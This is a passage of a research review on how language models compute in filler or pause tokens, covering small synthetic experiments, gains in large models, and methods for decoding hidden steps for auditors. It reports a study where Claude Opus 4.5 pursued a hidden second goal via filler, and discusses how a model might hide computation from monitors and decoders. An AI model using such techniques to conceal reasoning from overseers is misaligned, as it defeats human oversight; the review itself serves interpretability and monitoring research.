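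To check that the dots held useful results, the researchers took a model trained on lists of 14 numbers with 184 dots, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. That fits the proposed method, because 14 numbers form only 91 pairs, so an efficient network could finish the sums about halfway through the dots.

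The retrained layer might have done the computation itself, so Pfau and colleagues ran a control. They repeated the test on a model for one-digit numbers, a version of the task easy enough to solve without dots. In this test, 2% of the dots were enough for 100% accuracy, so the retrained layer needed many dots only when the task was hard.

The result leaves open whether a four-layer network without dots can solve the puzzle for twelve numbers. A rough estimate by Sanford and colleagues suggests that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle up to 10,000 numbers, though Pfau and colleagues, who cite it, consider this unrealistic given the limits of learning. If the estimate is even roughly right, a solution without dots existed for twelve numbers, but training failed to find it. In that case, the dots made a solution easier to learn rather than making one possible.

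### Disguised numbers

In the second task, 2SUM, the model counts how many pairs in a list add up to zero in every column. An ordinary transformer can do this in one forward pass, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the numbers. They shifted every digit according to one of ten fixed patterns and named the pattern only in the last token of the question. Earlier positions cannot attend to that token, so the network first processes the numbers without the information needed to decode them.

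The filler in this task repeats each disguised number and puts a dot after it. This adds no information, but the repeated numbers and dots come after the pattern token, so the network can undo the shifts at those positions. At the answer position, it can then compare the restored numbers, which appear in the text only when the reasoning is written out.

Accuracy was 95.1% with written reasoning, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. Filler recovered about 90% of the benefit of written reasoning. The accuracy reported for each condition is the best of five runs, which varied a good deal, so it shows what training can achieve more than a typical result.

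This setup resembles the common case where a user pastes a long document and asks a question at the end. A model that begins by repeating the question gets extra positions to process the document after seeing the question, even if the repetition looks like padding.

### Why the dots were hard to learn

The same experiments also show how easily training fails. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, without any written pair sums, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed near 71% for all three random starting points, about the same as without dots. The dots allowed enough extra computation to solve the puzzle, and the same architecture had solved it before, but these models didn't learn to use the dots.

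The likely reason is a lack of useful feedback, since the only feedback from an example with dots is whether the answer is true or false. To benefit from the dots, the network must add the right pair at each one, look for a third number in the next layer, and collect the matches at the end. Learning any one of these steps helps little without the others. Training on written pair sums gives feedback on each addition separately, and the same weights can then do the additions at the dots. Scoring the output at the dots can't provide this feedback, because the correct output there is always another dot.

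Written reasoning helped only if it had the right form. Pfau and colleagues tried a more natural method that checks one column of digits at a time. Given 15, 75, 22 and 13, it starts with 15, 75 and 22. Their first digits add up to 10, so it checks their second digits, which add up to 12, and rejects the triple. It rejects the next two triples on their first digits alone. It then reaches 75, 22 and 13, where both columns add up to 10.

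A person might well work this way, because it avoids pointless additions. But each step depends on earlier results, which filler cannot support, so the network would have to discover the pairwise method to use the dots. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these chains and dots did no better with dots than models without dots. The exception, on lists of ten numbers, still scored 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it seems to have made little use of them.

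This matters because most of the human reasoning that language models train on looks more like the column-by-column method. Pfau and colleagues concluded that ordinary chains of thought would not be enough to teach a model to use filler, at least on this task.

### Parity with hints

London and Kanade had the same difficulty with parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. They trained a two-layer transformer on strings of 20 to 300 bits and, in one condition, added as many pause tokens as bits. When they scored only the final answer, no version of the model did better than chance at any length.

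They then added hints, which are extra labels for the model to predict during training. With pauses, the labels are the outputs of the first layer of the threshold circuit for parity (whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on), so the hints give the model half the solution.

A model without pauses cannot use these hints under causal masking. This masking lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last bit's position can attend to the whole string. London and Kanade instead gave this model the running parity, the parity of all bits up to the current one, as a hint. They also tested a model with neither pauses nor causal masking, which could use the same hints as the pause model.

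With causal masking and no pauses, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. It stayed nearly perfect until about 200 bits without the mask, and the pause model did even better.

The two masked models are hard to compare because their hints differ as well as their tokens. Running parity solves the problem serially and may be a poor hint for a two-layer network. The comparison with the unmasked model is fairer, since both models learned from the same labels. It suggests that pauses help partly by providing positions that can attend to the whole input. London and Kanade think pauses also help by letting the network store partial results in separate positions from the input bits.

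### Reading the hidden steps back

If a model trained on written steps carries out those steps at the dots, someone might be able to read them there. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried this with a four-layer, 34M-parameter model for 3SUM on lists of seven three-digit numbers. Half the training examples included written reasoning, and the model produced dots in the filler setting.

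Bharadwaj used the logit lens, which takes the hidden states of earlier layers and converts them to token probabilities using the network's final conversion step. This shows which token the network would output if it stopped at a given layer. In the first two layers, the most probable tokens were mainly numbers from the puzzle and its intermediate steps. Dots began to appear in the third layer and dominated in the fourth. Even there, the second most probable token was often a number from the written solution.

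Bharadwaj then changed the software so that whenever a dot was the most probable token, it picked the most probable token that was not a dot and continued from there. This produced readable reasoning steps, and the model's final answers remained about as accurate. Replacing the dots with random tokens worked much worse.

London and Kanade cite this work as a reason to worry less about hidden reasoning, but it supports that conclusion only weakly. The software fed each recovered token back into the model. After the first few tokens, the model was continuing a written solution, which half its training data had taught it to do. The recovered text may therefore be a solution the model could have written instead of dots, rather than a record of what it computed while producing them.

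It is also unclear how much the model needed the dots. In the experiments by Pfau and colleagues, a similar model solved lists of six numbers without them. Bharadwaj describes the written examples as following the column-by-column method, which had failed to teach models to use dots. The logit lens results are more informative because they come from hidden states and do not depend on the changed decoding. They show that the hidden states can contain numbers related to the task when the model outputs a dot. A stronger test would be to change those hidden states and check whether the answer changes.

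### Replacing written steps with blanks

More recent methods begin with full written reasoning and remove it in stages. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that this can work for a harder version of parity, in which only $k$ of the $n$ input bits count and the model has to learn from examples which ones.

There are about 145 million ways to choose a secret set of 16 bits from 30. A guess that misses just one of the 16 does no better than a coin toss, so training cannot build on partial success. Earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite proves that gradient-based training cannot do appreciably better than guessing on this problem if it uses only final answers, its gradients are slightly inexact, and the numbers of examples and steps are polynomial in $n$.

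Written steps divide the problem into a tree. For 16 secret bits, the chain first gives the parity of eight pairs. It then combines these into four results, then two, then the final answer. The training has four stages:

1. The model sees all the written steps and learns to predict each one.
2. Blanks replace the eight pair results, so the model has to compute them internally to get the next four.
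3. Blanks also replace those four results.
4. Blanks replace the last two intermediate results, leaving the model with only the input bits and blanks.

At each stage, the model has to learn only one new level, because it learned the levels below in earlier stages. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers learns the task this way from a polynomial number of examples. In their experiment with 30 bits, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy. Its error jumped each time more written steps were removed, then quickly returned to near zero. After training, each layer attended to exactly the two earlier results needed for each step at its level.

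The blanks can hold every intermediate result, but each level of the tree still takes a layer, so this method would need ten layers for a secret set of 1,024 bits.

The proof depends on a network designed around the solution. Fixed gates let each layer change only the positions for its own level of the tree. A special attention mask lets each step see only lower levels, and a fixed function turns the average of two bits into their parity. Training still has to find which two earlier positions each step should combine, which is a real learning problem, but an ordinary language model doesn't have the rest of the solution's structure built in. Training also requires a correct written solution for every example, although the finished model doesn't use the written steps.

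### Blank blocks in pretrained models

Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to pretrained models with up to 3 billion parameters. They inserted "memory blocks" after the question. Each block consists of the same few special tokens for every question, so these are pause tokens as the term is used here. The training data contained 386,000 school mathematics questions with solutions written as short calculations.

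Suppose a model has to work out how many eggs are left from three boxes of 12 after five break. The written steps are 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31. In the first stage of training, the model has to predict the second step after the first memory block, without seeing the first step. It can do this only if it has worked out 36 without writing it. In the second stage, there are no written steps, and the model has to give the final answer after every block.

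On the GSM8K test, these models did much better than models trained to answer directly, but worse than models that wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer | Memory blocks | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

Aichberger and Hochreiter's gain over direct answers is far larger than the one point Goyal and colleagues saw on GSM8K, and it needed no pauses in pretraining. The written steps didn't have to be parallel either, whereas for 3SUM they did. One likely reason is that Aichberger and Hochreiter trained the model to predict a specific result after each block, while Pfau and colleagues only mixed examples of written steps with examples of dots and left the network to connect the two. School math problems also take few steps, so a model with enough layers may be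 able to fit many of them into one pass.

Aichberger and Hochreiter first considered replacing the written steps gradually, much as in the parity experiment, but found the training signal too weak. The model could predict the next step from earlier steps that were still visible and ignore the blocks. They therefore hid all the other written steps from the start.

This comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the extra positions. The models that answered directly were never trained on the written steps, so training on those steps may have taught the other models better arithmetic. After the second stage, the 1B model's accuracy also stayed near 43% across a wide range of block counts and sizes. If the model needed the extra positions for computation, accuracy might be expected to depend more on how many it had. The later blocks did have some effect, though, since the model's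 answers kept changing from block to block, with more corrections than new mistakes.

Models trained this way can answer sooner, which gives developers a practical reason to pursue the training. The 3B model with memory blocks began its answer after 28 milliseconds, compared with 754 for the model that wrote out its reasoning, because a network can process fixed tokens all at once. Learning to use blank tokens is difficult, but that difficulty is a poor safeguard, since a developer who already has written solutions can use them to teach a faster model that no longer writes them.

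### Choosing when to pause, and learning from rewards

In all these methods, the designer decides where the filler or pause tokens go. A model could instead learn to pause where a problem is hard. Goyal and colleagues suggested using the model's confidence to set the number of pauses, and Aichberger and Hochreiter report that Kim and colleagues (2025) insert pause tokens where confidence is low. This could avoid wasting computation on easy tokens, but the network would still have to learn what to compute at a pause.

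Reinforcement learning on final answers would remove the need for written solutions. But with a fixed row of pauses, the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and that kind of feedback failed for 3SUM and parity. If the model generates the pauses itself, rewards can also make it pause more often, but only if pausing already helps some of the time. Aichberger and Hochreiter suggest rewarding final answers as future work, in their second stage, after the model has learned to use the blocks from written steps.

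A large model might not need that preparation. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 benefit from filler without any training for it. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the ability that such a model already has.

### What carries over to large models

Results on small synthetic tasks are good evidence that hidden computation is possible, because the experimenter knows the correct method, can generate as many new examples as needed, and can train the same network with and without filler tokens. When a model solves 3SUM with filler dots and fails without them, memorised facts or helpful wording cannot explain the difference. These explanations are much harder to rule out for a large model on a language benchmark.

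The failures generalize less well to large pretrained models. A four-layer model trained from random weights must learn arithmetic, search and the use of dots at once, from a single puzzle. A large pretrained model can already do arithmetic, recall facts and combine information from many positions, so it may need only a small change to do some of that work at a dot. The small experiments show that useless feedback can prevent learning from scratch, but they can't show how much feedback a model needs when it already has most of the required skills.

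Pfau and colleagues warned in 2024 that larger models might be able to use filler, even though the large models of the time failed to. They still expected integer addition to be too simple for filler to help a large model. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have since benefited from filler on questions that ask for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

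## What large models do with filler they were not trained to use

### From no gain to large gains

A simple way to test whether a large model can use filler tokens is to replace its written reasoning with dots and measure how often it still answers correctly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know why a chain of thought improves answers. If the extra tokens helped only by allowing more computation, the steps that mattered might never appear in the text.

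For each question, they had the model write 100 chains of thought. They then replaced the reasoning with rows of "..." tokens, from none up to the length of the longest chain. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight multiple-choice tasks and dropped slightly on some, perhaps because such rows were unlike the model's training text.

Most of these tasks left little room for a gain, since even written reasoning added less than five points on seven of the eight. The most informative result is on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% but dots still gave no gain.

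GPT-4 was a partial exception that year. It did better with filler on school mathematics, but not clearly on other mathematical tasks. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not improve with filler.

Newer models gain much more from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* recounts Ryan Greenblatt's finding that recent Gemini Pro and Claude Opus models do better with filler on multi-hop questions, which require recalling several facts in sequence. A two-hop question might ask for the element whose atomic number is the age at which some author died. On three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 18% to 34% when a count to 300 came before the answer. Outsiders can't see inside these models or check what their developers trained them on, so the best evidence on how filler helps comes from models with public weights.

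### Four tasks with a known hidden step

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks tested DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). They chose questions that require working out an intermediate value, so they knew what to look for in the hidden states.

- **One-fact addition.** What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93? The hidden value is 35 and the answer is 128.
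- **Two-fact addition.** What is the atomic number of iridium plus the atomic number of bromine? The hidden values are 77 and 35, which make 112.
- **Letter position.** What is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana? The hidden value is Chandigarh.
- **System of equations.** If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? The model has to get from 50 to 100, 79 and 158, and then to 129. The prompt also defines other variables that have nothing to do with the answer.

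For one-fact addition, the researchers kept only facts that the model got right at least three times out of four when asked directly. Wrong answers on this task are therefore mostly due to trouble using a fact rather than not knowing it.

The researchers prompted the model to give only the answer. They put a line of filler (dots, numbers in order, or the alphabet) between the question and the word "Answer:". Five worked examples before the question contained the same kind of filler. The table gives accuracy without filler and the best reported accuracy with it. Kimi K2.5 is a later version of Kimi K2 that its developer trained with reinforcement learning to write chains of thought. The researchers suppressed that reasoning by giving the model an empty reasoning section.

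| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 (easier version) | 18.4% | 36.4% |
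| System of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

With counting filler, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points on two-fact addition, even though 135 of the 1,500 questions went from wrong to right. The filler must therefore also have turned many right answers wrong.

The gain on equations is probably consistent with the theory, even though blank tokens add parallel width and each step in this task needs the result of the one before. In theory, the only limit is that filler can't take a model past the depth its layers allow, and about 60 layers are probably enough for a chain of four small sums. A model with enough layers can still fail because it has to pick out the right variables and hold several values at once in only a few positions. Filler may help by adding positions, though no experiment here tests this directly.

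These problems are also small enough that a person with a periodic table and an atlas could solve one in about a minute. Brauer and colleagues did not measure whether filler extends the no-CoT time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. We can't infer from doubled accuracy on four-step sums whether dots would help a model plan something that takes a person half an hour.

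### The kind of filler and its position

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally on one-fact addition. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the numbers or letters, accuracy levelled off about ten points lower, but still above the score without filler. They conclude that the content of the filler hardly matters as long as the sequence isn't disruptive. Longer filler helped more up to a point, but after that the gain flattened and then shrank.

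Filler placed before the question produces no gain, which is a useful control because the prompt is equally long and odd either way. If strange text alone improved the model's answers, the position of the dots would not matter.

The gain also appears when the model writes the filler itself. The researchers showed Kimi K2.5 worked examples with filler and told it not to reason in words, then let it write freely. It produced the requested filler in 927 of 1,300 attempts. Most of the other attempts skipped the dots and answered at once, and about 1% reasoned in words anyway. Accuracy on equations rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counted numbers. These figures exclude the attempts that broke the format, which may not have been a random sample.

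Counting may have done better here because it uses more tokens. The researchers report that a number usually takes two tokens and a dot only one, so 25 numbers would give the network about twice as many positions as 25 dots.

Kimi K2.5 wrote filler because it was prompted to. The experiment shows that a model can benefit from dots it writes itself, but not that a model would start writing them unprompted because they help.

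### Mixed results in other models

Size alone doesn't predict whether a model can use filler. Brauer and colleagues also tried a 480-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which improved only from 43% to 47% on letter position and not at all on addition.

Results were more mixed for a smaller relative, Qwen3-235B. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda gave it 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi and random tokens. Each kind was a single sequence used for every question. All 17 helped the model count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped with arithmetic involving five to seven nested operations, which it almost always got wrong anyway.

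On four-digit multiplication, the effect depended on the kind of filler and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy when the prompt had no examples and raised it when the prompt had ten. The fillers that lowered accuracy most without examples generally raised it most with five or ten. So the claim that content hardly matters holds for the dots, counting and alphabet that Brauer and colleagues compared, always with five examples, but not for filler in general.

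Filler can also change a model's behaviour without helping it compute anything. Qwen3.5-397B gained 1.5 points on multiplication when the filler was Fibonacci numbers, but its accuracy fell close to zero with lists of animals, fruits or colours because it produced long outputs instead of short answers. Some accuracy gains from filler could also come from changes in behaviour.

In one of their experiments, they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier, including the question, so those positions could not work on it. Qwen3-235B still gained from filler on multiplication without worked examples. The gain must have come from something else, such as the shift in positions or a change in how attention spreads over the prompt. Higher accuracy with filler is therefore not enough to show hidden reasoning, which is why the internal evidence from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 matters.

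Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and found that many gained from filler, by up to 13 percentage points. They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a hidden second goal alongside its main task: satisfying a rule in modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). With filler, the model could satisfy the rule without losing accuracy on the main task. The filler was the same for every question, so it could not reveal the second goal. They don't claim that a model could use filler to evade a monitor while misbehaving in a realistic setting, and the rule is far simpler than most plans a model would have reason to hide.

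### Smaller models

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested whether filler helps models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and found the largest gains in the smallest model. They inserted between 16 and 8,192 copies of one character, such as a space, a line break or a full stop, just before "Answer:" in prompts with no worked examples.

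On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 53.0% with 64 spaces, and its largest gain with any character was 12.4 points. Qwen2.5-32B gained at most about a quarter of a point from spaces on either ARC or MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Gemma-3-4B lost two to three points on MMLU at every number of spaces tested. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy in most cases fell towards the level of guessing.

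Jang and colleagues think the extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The 12.4-point gain comes from the best combination of six characters and many lengths, which they picked using the same questions they measured the gain on. They also scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D after "Answer:", without having them write out an answer. A few blank spaces might make a weak model better at choosing a letter without helping it with the science.

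Their experiments on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 are more interesting because its developers published copies of the model saved throughout training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks made the model worse at ARC. Its score with filler caught up with its score without filler, and slightly passed it, only in the last part of pretraining. During later training to follow instructions, every saved copy scored about one point higher with filler. One point is only about 12 questions, and all the copies answered the same questions, so this only suggests that ordinary training can teach a model to use filler.

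Some models seem to develop this ability without being trained for it, but at least one deliberate attempt to strengthen it failed. Baherwani and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-235B, which developed strong preferences for particular filler, but the gain from filler did not persist when they tested the model afterwards. Supervised finetuning also failed.

Gains from filler are measured against answering at once, so they don't show that written reasoning works by taking up space. Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many chains of thought for the same question and paired shorter and longer ones that followed the same plan. Across 25 models, the extra tokens made almost no difference to accuracy in any model that had learned to reason independently of the others. Where longer chains did help, the extra text contained more checking. Once a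 model is writing useful steps, extra tokens alone seem to add little.

### Following a number through the dots

Brauer and colleagues studied the hidden states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 in three ways, using copies of the models compressed to 4 bits. They first confirmed that compression didn't remove the gain from filler.

They first measured attention from the position that produces the answer. Most of it goes to the instructions and worked examples, with or without filler. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, attention from this position to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, it drops to 3–4% in that layer, while the dots receive 13% if there are ten of them and 18% if there are a hundred. In the middle layers, the dots attend to the question, and later dots attend to earlier ones. Information can thus travel from the question to the answer through the dots, whereas without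 filler it mostly has to come straight from the question.

Jang and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma-3-4B. In a medical question about creatine kinase, some of the blank spaces attended strongly to the word "kinase" and, in a later layer, to the correct option. The researchers picked this example because adding filler had corrected the model's answer, so it can't show how common the pattern is. Attention also shows where information could flow but reveals little about what the network does with it.

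To see what the dots contained, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read off the most probable token at each layer, as Bharadwaj had done with a small model. When the model adds the atomic numbers of iridium (77) and bromine (35), for example, with ten dots before the answer, 77 typically appears at the early dots and 35 at later ones. The sum, 112, appears only in the last layers, just before the answer.

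In questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first number was most often the most probable number at the label "Filler:" in layer 50, where it ranked first in 79% of cases. This label comes just before the dots, so it serves as filler too. The second number reached 58% at one of the dots in layer 51, and the sum reached 88.5% at the answer position in layer 59.

When the model got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers usually still appeared in the readings, but their sum did not. The model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. With readings pooled across all filler positions, the sum was among the top two numbers in 22% of correct cases and 2% of wrong ones. On questions about capitals, the capital's name was itself harder to find when the answer was wrong, which suggests that the model sometimes never recalled it.

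### Moving stored states between questions

A number can be present at a dot without affecting the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested whether the numbers affected the answer by copying what the network had stored at the dots for one question into its run on another.

Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and another for Kierkegaard's plus 93. The answers are 128 and 135. The experiment goes like this:

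1. Run the model on the Kierkegaard question, the donor, and save its KV cache, the stored vectors through which later positions attend to earlier ones.
2. Run the model on the Mozart question, the target, up to the answer.
3. Replace the stored vectors at the target's dots with those from the donor's dots, and leave everything else alone.
4. Let the model answer, and see how probable 135 has become.

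With 100 dots, this moved the donor's answer from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of the 500 pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where it had got the donor question right and the target question wrong.

On equations, the transplant moved the donor's answer from 236th place to 15th. The model gave that answer in only 6.4% of pairs, though the transplant changed its answer in 34.7%. Most of the changed answers were correct for neither question. This isn't surprising, since the answer position can still attend to the target question in the prompt, so the model is working from two conflicting sources.

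A finer version used two-fact addition with 50 dots. The two questions shared one element and differed in the other, so only one number could change the answer. The filler line had 53 positions, and the logit lens often found the first number at 12 of them. Transplanting all 53 positions moved the donor's answer up 70 ranks. Transplanting only those 12 moved it up 65 ranks, while transplanting the other 41 moved it by 12 ranks and never produced the donor's answer. The second number gave a similar result. The positions where the lens finds a number are largely the ones that affect the answer.

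The transplants are convincing evidence that the model uses what is stored at the dots, but weaker evidence that it does the computation there. Each transplant copies every layer at a position, so it carries over both the recalled number and anything the network has copied from the question, such as Kierkegaard's name. The answer position could then recall his age by itself. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because the logit lens shows the number itself at the filler positions. Settling the question would require replacing only the part of the hidden state that represents the number.

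For Qwen3-235B the evidence is less direct. Baherwani and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from hidden states, to predict the correct answer from the filler positions. From layer 15 onwards, the probes did better when the filler was animal names, which helped the model a lot, than when it was Fibonacci numbers, which helped only a little. But as the researchers point out, a probe can find information that the network never uses. They also transplanted hidden states from runs with animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers, which closed over 90% of the accuracy gap when done in the first 30 or so of the model's 94 layers. Early hidden states still mostly reflect the tokens themselves, however, so the transplant may do little more than replace the Fibonacci numbers with animal names.

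### One forward pass, spread out

When a row of dots replaces a chain of thought, the network doesn't seem to use the dots in the same way. Brauer and colleagues compared three ways of solving the same 500 systems of equations with DeepSeek V3, and used the logit lens to see where each intermediate value appeared.

Without filler, the whole chain appears at the answer position. In the example with bec and cad, the early values appear in lower layers and the later ones in higher layers, all within one forward pass. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the dots. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the position where it is written.

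This fits the fact that a written result goes back in at the first layer, while a result held at a dot can be used only by higher layers. The dots give the network more space to work in during its usual single pass, but the number of layers still limits how many steps it can take in a row.

This is the best evidence from a large model that filler behaves as the theory predicts. But it comes from one task and a visual comparison of averages, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim that the two methods use different algorithms. If the pattern holds more widely, dots may help a model with a task it could almost do without writing out its reasoning, but they won't let it carry out a long plan in which each step depends on the last.

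### Decoding the hidden steps without an answer key

The logit lens results above depend on knowing which numbers to look for, which an auditor who finds a row of dots in a transcript would not know. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a method that uses only the hidden states and needs no training or answer key.

1. Save the hidden states at every layer for every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to each one in the upper half of the network, where it is more reliable. Subtract the average over many questions of the same kind, so that tokens which always score high, such as formatting, drop away.
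3. Add up each token's scores over all layers and positions, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or things the first model had in mind.

One such list begins with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5", "Np" and "uranium" a little further down. The judge doesn't see the question or the model's answer, but the list points clearly to boron and neptunium, elements 5 and 93. Chinese words appear because both models often represent ideas in Chinese even when the prompt is in English.

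The table shows how often the method recovered the hidden value, or both values for two-fact addition, within its top two guesses. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly. The middle column gives the results without a judge, taking the top two numbers or words in the list as the guesses. The last column gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better of the two judges.

| Task | Model | No judge | With judge |
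|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

In the equations task, when the middle variable's value wasn't at the top of the list, the next value in the calculation usually was. On Kimi K2.5, the method found both atomic numbers without a judge in 80.6% of cases, so reinforcement learning on written reasoning had not made this computation harder to read.

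### What the judge adds

The judge raised recovery from 35% to 82% without guessing from general knowledge of the task. When the researchers gave it a list from a different question of the same kind, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

They then removed everything except numbers from the lists for two-fact addition. The judge's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 36.4% on DeepSeek V3 and from 90.0% to 73.1% on Kimi K2, about the same as the lists gave without a judge. The judge had been using the names of elements to choose among the listed numbers. Equations had no such names, and the judge did not improve accuracy on them.

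In the last control, Brauer and colleagues kept the names but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Accuracy fell to 39.2% on DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% on Kimi K2. They conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list rather than producing them itself. This seems a little too strong, because with the right numbers gone, a judge that only chose from the list would almost never have named both. The judge presumably worked them out from the names, for example by knowing that boron is element 5. Its answers are still useful to an auditor, since the word "boron" in the hidden states is also evidence of what the model was doing. But the rate with a judge measures how well someone can interpret the hidden states, so the rate without one is a better guide to how plainly the number itself appears there.

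Although the method uses no answer key, it relies on other information. On the addition tasks, the judge's prompt specifies that the model was doing a calculation and how many numbers to name. Subtracting the average requires a large set of similar questions, which an auditor with only one strange transcript might not have. Without subtraction, the judge's accuracy on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions with ten dots fell from 82.4% to 73.8%. With counting filler, subtraction sometimes made the results worse because it removed digits that the model was using both as filler and as intermediate results.

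### Where the decoder might fail

Every hidden value in these tests is a number or a name. An intention to deceive has no single token, though a good judge might infer it from related words in the list. A probability distribution, or an idea that the network never represents in words, would be harder to find. The method also misses anything carried by attention patterns or by parts of the hidden state that the logit lens doesn't convert into tokens. A different lens that accounts for how a hidden state affects later layers found the same numbers in the same places. This strengthens the results for these tasks but doesn't show what either lens would miss on other tasks.

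Training also gave the models no reason to hide their computation, which is why DeepSeek V3 represents 77 in a form that the output layer can read. A model trained to avoid detection might spread a value over many positions or make its hidden states look like harmless activity. Whether a decoder could recover the value from such a model is an open question, and the high recovery rates on atomic numbers provide little evidence about it.

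Finally, the decoder needs the full hidden states, roughly 50 megabytes per question in these experiments. Outside researchers can get them for models with public weights but not for Claude, Gemini or GPT, so only the companies that run those models could apply the method to them.

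## Training models to shorten or recode their reasoning

Filler makes a model's output longer, but developers usually want the same answers from fewer tokens, because long written reasoning is slow and expensive. Some methods for shortening it produce terse English, while others produce symbols that mean nothing outside the model.

### Short drafts and missing words

The simplest way to shorten a model's reasoning is to ask for this in the prompt. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) instructed models to think step by step but to use at most five words per step, and showed them a few examples written by hand. Nothing enforced the limit. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops and has 12 left, and the model must work out how many he gave away. An ordinary chain of thought takes six numbered steps, while the draft is just "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

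On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 95.4% with ordinary reasoning, using 205 tokens, and 91.1% with drafts, using 44. It scored 53.3% when it answered immediately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were similar. Both models are old now, but these results show that a model can keep most of the benefit of written reasoning with about a fifth of the tokens.

With the examples, Claude wrote 40 tokens per question and scored 91.4%. Without them, it wrote 74 tokens and scored 65.5%, slightly above the 61.9% it got by answering directly, so the content of the tokens mattered more than their number. Small models lost more from shortening their reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 59.1% with ordinary reasoning to 43.1% with drafts.

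Prompting gives only loose control over length. When Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to cut the words in its GSM8K reasoning by half, it cut the tokens by 11%. They therefore trained models to leave words out:

1. The model solves the training problems with full written reasoning, and the researchers discard the wrong solutions.
2. A small separate model, LLMLingua-2, scores the importance of each token. Its own training came from GPT-4's judgments of which words in a text matter.
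3. The researchers delete the lowest-scoring tokens, choosing at random for each solution how much to keep, from half to all of it.
4. They finetune the model to write the thinned text. Each question comes with the proportion to keep, so a user can set it later.

Equations score high, and connecting words such as "so" and "since" score low. In one problem, Marcus is half as old as Leo and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26, and the task is to find Leo's age. The shortened reasoning includes "26 - 5 21 Marcus half Leo's age twice Marcus" and ends with the correct answer, 42.

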